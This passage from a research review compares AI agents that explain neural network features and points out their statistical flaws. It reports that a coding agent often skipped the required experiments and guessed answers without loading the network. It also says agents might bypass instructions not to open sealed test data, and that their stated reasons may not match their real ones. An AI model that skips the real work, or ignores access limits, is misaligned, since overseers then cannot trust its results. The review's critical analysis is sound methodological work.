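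Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 networks with planted preferences, such as a bird detector whose score drops when the background isn't a beach. The agent's explanations predicted the networks' scores better than explanations from three other methods, including an ensemble that ran ten agents without this revision step and kept the best explanation. For strong preferences, a language model that knew the planted preference judged the agent's explanation closer to it than a rival method's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage over the 50% expected if the methods did equally well.

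Another ten networks each had two planted properties. When the network needed both, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. The cooker and fridge example showed the same problem with substitutes.

The agent has up to ten rounds. If no explanation passes, it returns the one that fitted best. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, but each extra round gives a wrong explanation another chance to pass. If that chance were 10% in each round, the chance that a wrong explanation would pass within ten rounds would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Using new pictures in each round prevents the agent from fitting its explanation to one set, but doesn't remove this added risk.

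The test pictures also differ in more than the suspected property. Li and colleagues report that CLIP recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds, but generating a picture with a classroom background may also change the teacher's clothes or posture. The agent can edit a single property while exploring, which is closer to an intervention test, but its final check compares two groups of separately generated pictures.

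### Explaining units and circuits

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) used agents to explain sparse autoencoder units in language models and revise the explanations. One agent finds units that respond to a topic, and a second explains them. For each explanation, the second agent writes 12 texts that should activate the unit and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It scores the explanation on seven measures, then looks at the weakest score and revises the explanation.

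In one example, the first explanation was that a unit responded to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. When the agent revised it, it added that the phrasing was informal French. For another unit, one explanation about computer code and another about medical research did similarly well, so the agent reported both.

The overall results are much less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often a revised explanation ranked above the original:

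| Language model | A revised explanation ranked first | Units |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 83% | 60 |

They interpret all three figures as improvements. But each unit had one original explanation and four revised ones, so a revised one would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. The figures for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and GPT-4o mini's original explanations won almost twice as often as they would by chance. A fair comparison would choose one revised explanation in advance and compare it with the original on new texts.

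Each explanation also has its own test texts, so an explanation with easier texts can score higher without being better. Four of the seven measures depend on a language model's judgment.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of circuits, which are sets of components inside a network that together produce a behaviour. They used 84 small networks that other researchers had built from short programs, so they knew the role of each of the 163 components and could check the explanations against it.

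The agent, HyVE, observes a component's activity, proposes a role for it, and writes code to test the proposal. One network it examined calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". HyVE proposed that the network's first component detects "x". To test this, it swapped the component's activations between positions with and without an "x", then checked whether the output changed as if the letters had been swapped. If a test refutes a hypothesis, HyVE adds that hypothesis to a list of rejected ones and proposes another. After three failures, it keeps the latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation.

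| Language model | Correct category of role | Quality of role description (0 to 1) | Correct description of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The roles fell into only five categories, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best agents scored below 0.6 on them.

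People judged, on a sample of 17 components, that the three strongest models' hypotheses nearly always followed from the models' observations. Their tests were weaker. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude's code usually worked, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components involved in adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini had described the tasks of the small networks best, but here it often mistook activity that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. One circuit isn't enough to rank the models, but high accuracy on artificial networks doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere.

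### Agreement between models instead of a test

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) use several models to propose names and keep those the models agree on. They aim to find shortcuts, such as a classifier recognising applause by the laughter that often accompanies it.

The pipeline silences different tenth-of-a-second pieces of a recording to estimate which ones affect the classifier most. It keeps the top 10% and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains of 30 recordings per class. A text model condenses each model's descriptions into a list of five recurring sounds, and the pipeline keeps the sounds that appear in at least three of the six lists.

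Bolaños and colleagues trained two classifiers for each of five target sounds, one on recordings in which a second sound always accompanied the target and one on recordings without that sound. To see whether the first classifier had learned the shortcut, they compared its recall with and without the second sound:

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | What the pipeline found |
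|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94% | 87% | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 90% | 77% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 85% | 58% | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 89% | 71% | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79% | 80% | No mention of a clock |

The first four drops were statistically significant, so the pipeline named three of the four learned shortcuts. One of the six models identified the wind, but the agreement rule removed this correct name because the other five didn't.

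Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but most of their controls could hardly have produced one. The pipeline explained the second group of classifiers using recordings that didn't contain the accompanying sound, such as laughter, so it had no such sound to report. Only the dog classifier tested whether the pipeline would leave out a sound that was present but that the classifier didn't use. A stronger control would take the applause classifier trained without laughter and run it on recordings that contain laughter. If "laughter" still appeared in the explanation, the models would be describing the recordings rather than the classifier.

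Agreement also doesn't remove errors that several models share. Three of the six models detected an "explosion" in applause, and four detected "sneezing" in recordings of dogs. The pipeline produces candidates for a person to check, and a test like the comparison of recall could confirm them.

### Testing names on held-out data

HypotheSAEs, the method that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, comes closest to the full two-stage procedure. It looks for features of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks:

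1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of the texts.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the units and drops all but 20 of them.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts that strongly activate a unit and ten that weakly activate it, and ask what distinguishes them. Repeat this to get three candidate names, and keep the one with the highest F1 on 200 other texts.
4. Have a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, mark which held-out texts fit each name. Test whether each name predicts the outcome when the other 19 are in the same regression, with a Bonferroni limit of 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

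Testing the name as well as the unit matters because a unit can predict the outcome when its name doesn't. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Then

|S(name) − S(unit)| ≤ (1 − the lower of recall and precision) / q,

where q is the share of texts that don't fit the name or the share that don't activate the unit, whichever is lower. Suppose a unit is active in 5% of texts and raises the outcome by 0.20, and its name also fits 5% of texts. With recall and precision of 0.9, the limit is 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.105, so the name must raise the outcome by at least 0.095. With recall and precision of 0.75, the limit is 0.26, and the name might not predict the outcome at all.

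Movva and colleagues tested 20 names on each of three collections:

| Method | Headlines and clicks | Restaurant reviews and ratings | Speeches and political party | Total significant, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, for example, and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer. The website had randomly shown each reader one of two headlines for the same article, so differences in clicks came from the headlines. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so the regression can't establish which difference was responsible.

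In other tests, the right answers were known topics of Wikipedia articles. HypotheSAEs named two of the five topics exactly, and its other three names were slightly too narrow or too broad. A name may therefore be statistically significant and still be slightly wrong.

HypotheSAEs explains real-world outcomes such as clicks, but a user could apply it to a network's output instead. In the constructed case, it might well report rulers, because held-out data and a Bonferroni correction don't remove confounding. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to account for other recorded variables when selecting units. If one of those variables were the true diagnosis, the extended method would probably no longer report rulers.

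Hypotheses that a language model proposes from summaries seem less reliable than those from sparse autoencoders. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests hypotheses about how agents' behaviour changed during training. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved a language model's ability to tell two groups of samples apart. Only 3 of 14 hypotheses from summaries passed, a lower share than for either of the two sources that used sparse autoencoders. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a smaller difference. Sparse autoencoders produced valid hypotheses more often than summaries did when the task was to compare many models at once, but the two did about equally well otherwise. This may be because summaries leave out details needed for the harder comparisons.

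### Which human failings remain

Of these systems, only HypotheSAEs ends with a corrected test on data that played no part in choosing the names:

| System | Fresh data for the final test | Correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Select, Hypothesize and Verify | New images, but they also select the names | None mentioned |
| Self-reflective agent | New images in each round, with up to ten rounds | None mentioned |
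| Agent for autoencoder units | New texts for each explanation, but they also select the winner | Benjamini-Hochberg when finding units, none mentioned when explaining them |
| HyVE | New interventions for each hypothesis, but no separate final test | None mentioned |
| Audio pipeline | No test of the names | None |
| HypotheSAEs | Held-out texts | Bonferroni |

Automation greatly increases the number of comparisons. The usual corrections still work if the software counts every test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for generating hypotheses at large scale and testing them at large scale too.

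Revision is harder to correct for, because each hypothesis depends on how the last one failed. Like a person, the agent can revise freely on the exploration set but should get only one test on the confirmation set. File permissions must prevent the agent from opening the sealed confirmation files, since an instruction not to look at them is easier to bypass.

Even sealed data may not be new to a language model if its training text described them. Khan and colleagues left two circuits out of their benchmark because researchers had studied the behaviour so widely that an agent might reproduce the published explanation from its training. Public photographs carry a similar risk, so unpublished ones are better for confirming a hypothesis.

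A language model can also show something like confirmation bias. Li and colleagues' agent did worse on planted preferences that went against common associations, such as an apron detector's stronger response to men. They suggest that the model's expectations limited which hypotheses it considered. The image generator could also have contributed, if it drew unusual combinations less accurately.

Using one model for several jobs can hide its errors. A model that calls any straight-edged object a ruler would propose "ruler" while browsing, mark the same objects as rulers in the confirmation set, and accept the hypothesis even if the feature responds to straight edges in general. A different model might make fewer of the same mistakes, but having people label a sample is still worthwhile. Khan and colleagues used two language models as judges and kept the lower score, partly because models can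 favour their own answers. The results agreed substantially with human ratings, with a kappa of 0.76 for component descriptions.

An agent may also skip the test. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of their tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It intervened on the network in only 15 of them, relied on observation in 12, and in the other four guessed from example inputs and outputs without loading the network. It still described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same language model, so a correct answer is not evidence that an agent ran the experiment.

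### What automation makes easier

A program can keep a complete record of the search, which people find very hard to do. Li and colleagues' software saves each experiment's pictures, scores and descriptions in a report. A user can count the hypotheses, see which ones failed and check whether the agent changed its prediction after seeing a result. The record shows what the agent did, but the reasons the agent wrote down may not be why it made its choices.

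Blinding is also easier with a language model, because a user can start a new copy that has never received the network's labels, whereas a person who has seen them can't forget them. Li and colleagues' agent has a tool that describes generated pictures without access to the current hypotheses. HyVE hides the five categories of role until the agent has finished testing, so that the agent doesn't force its hypotheses into them. In the constructed case, one copy could browse the exploration set while another labelled the sealed photographs blind.

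The greatest advantage may be that a user can repeat the whole search quickly and cheaply. HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 on the collection of speeches. A ten-round run of the self-reflective agent cost about $3, so running it on the 40 networks in the planted-feature check would cost about $120. People would need weeks to browse that many networks.

The user could also shuffle the network's labels among the photographs, so that no feature has any real connection with them, and run the full loop 100 times. If the agent declared a finding in 30 of those runs, its rate of false alarms from chance would be about 30%. But shuffling would also break the link between rulers and malignant lesions, so this test can't show whether an agent would mistake that kind of link for a decisive feature. Testing that still requires networks whose decisive features are known.
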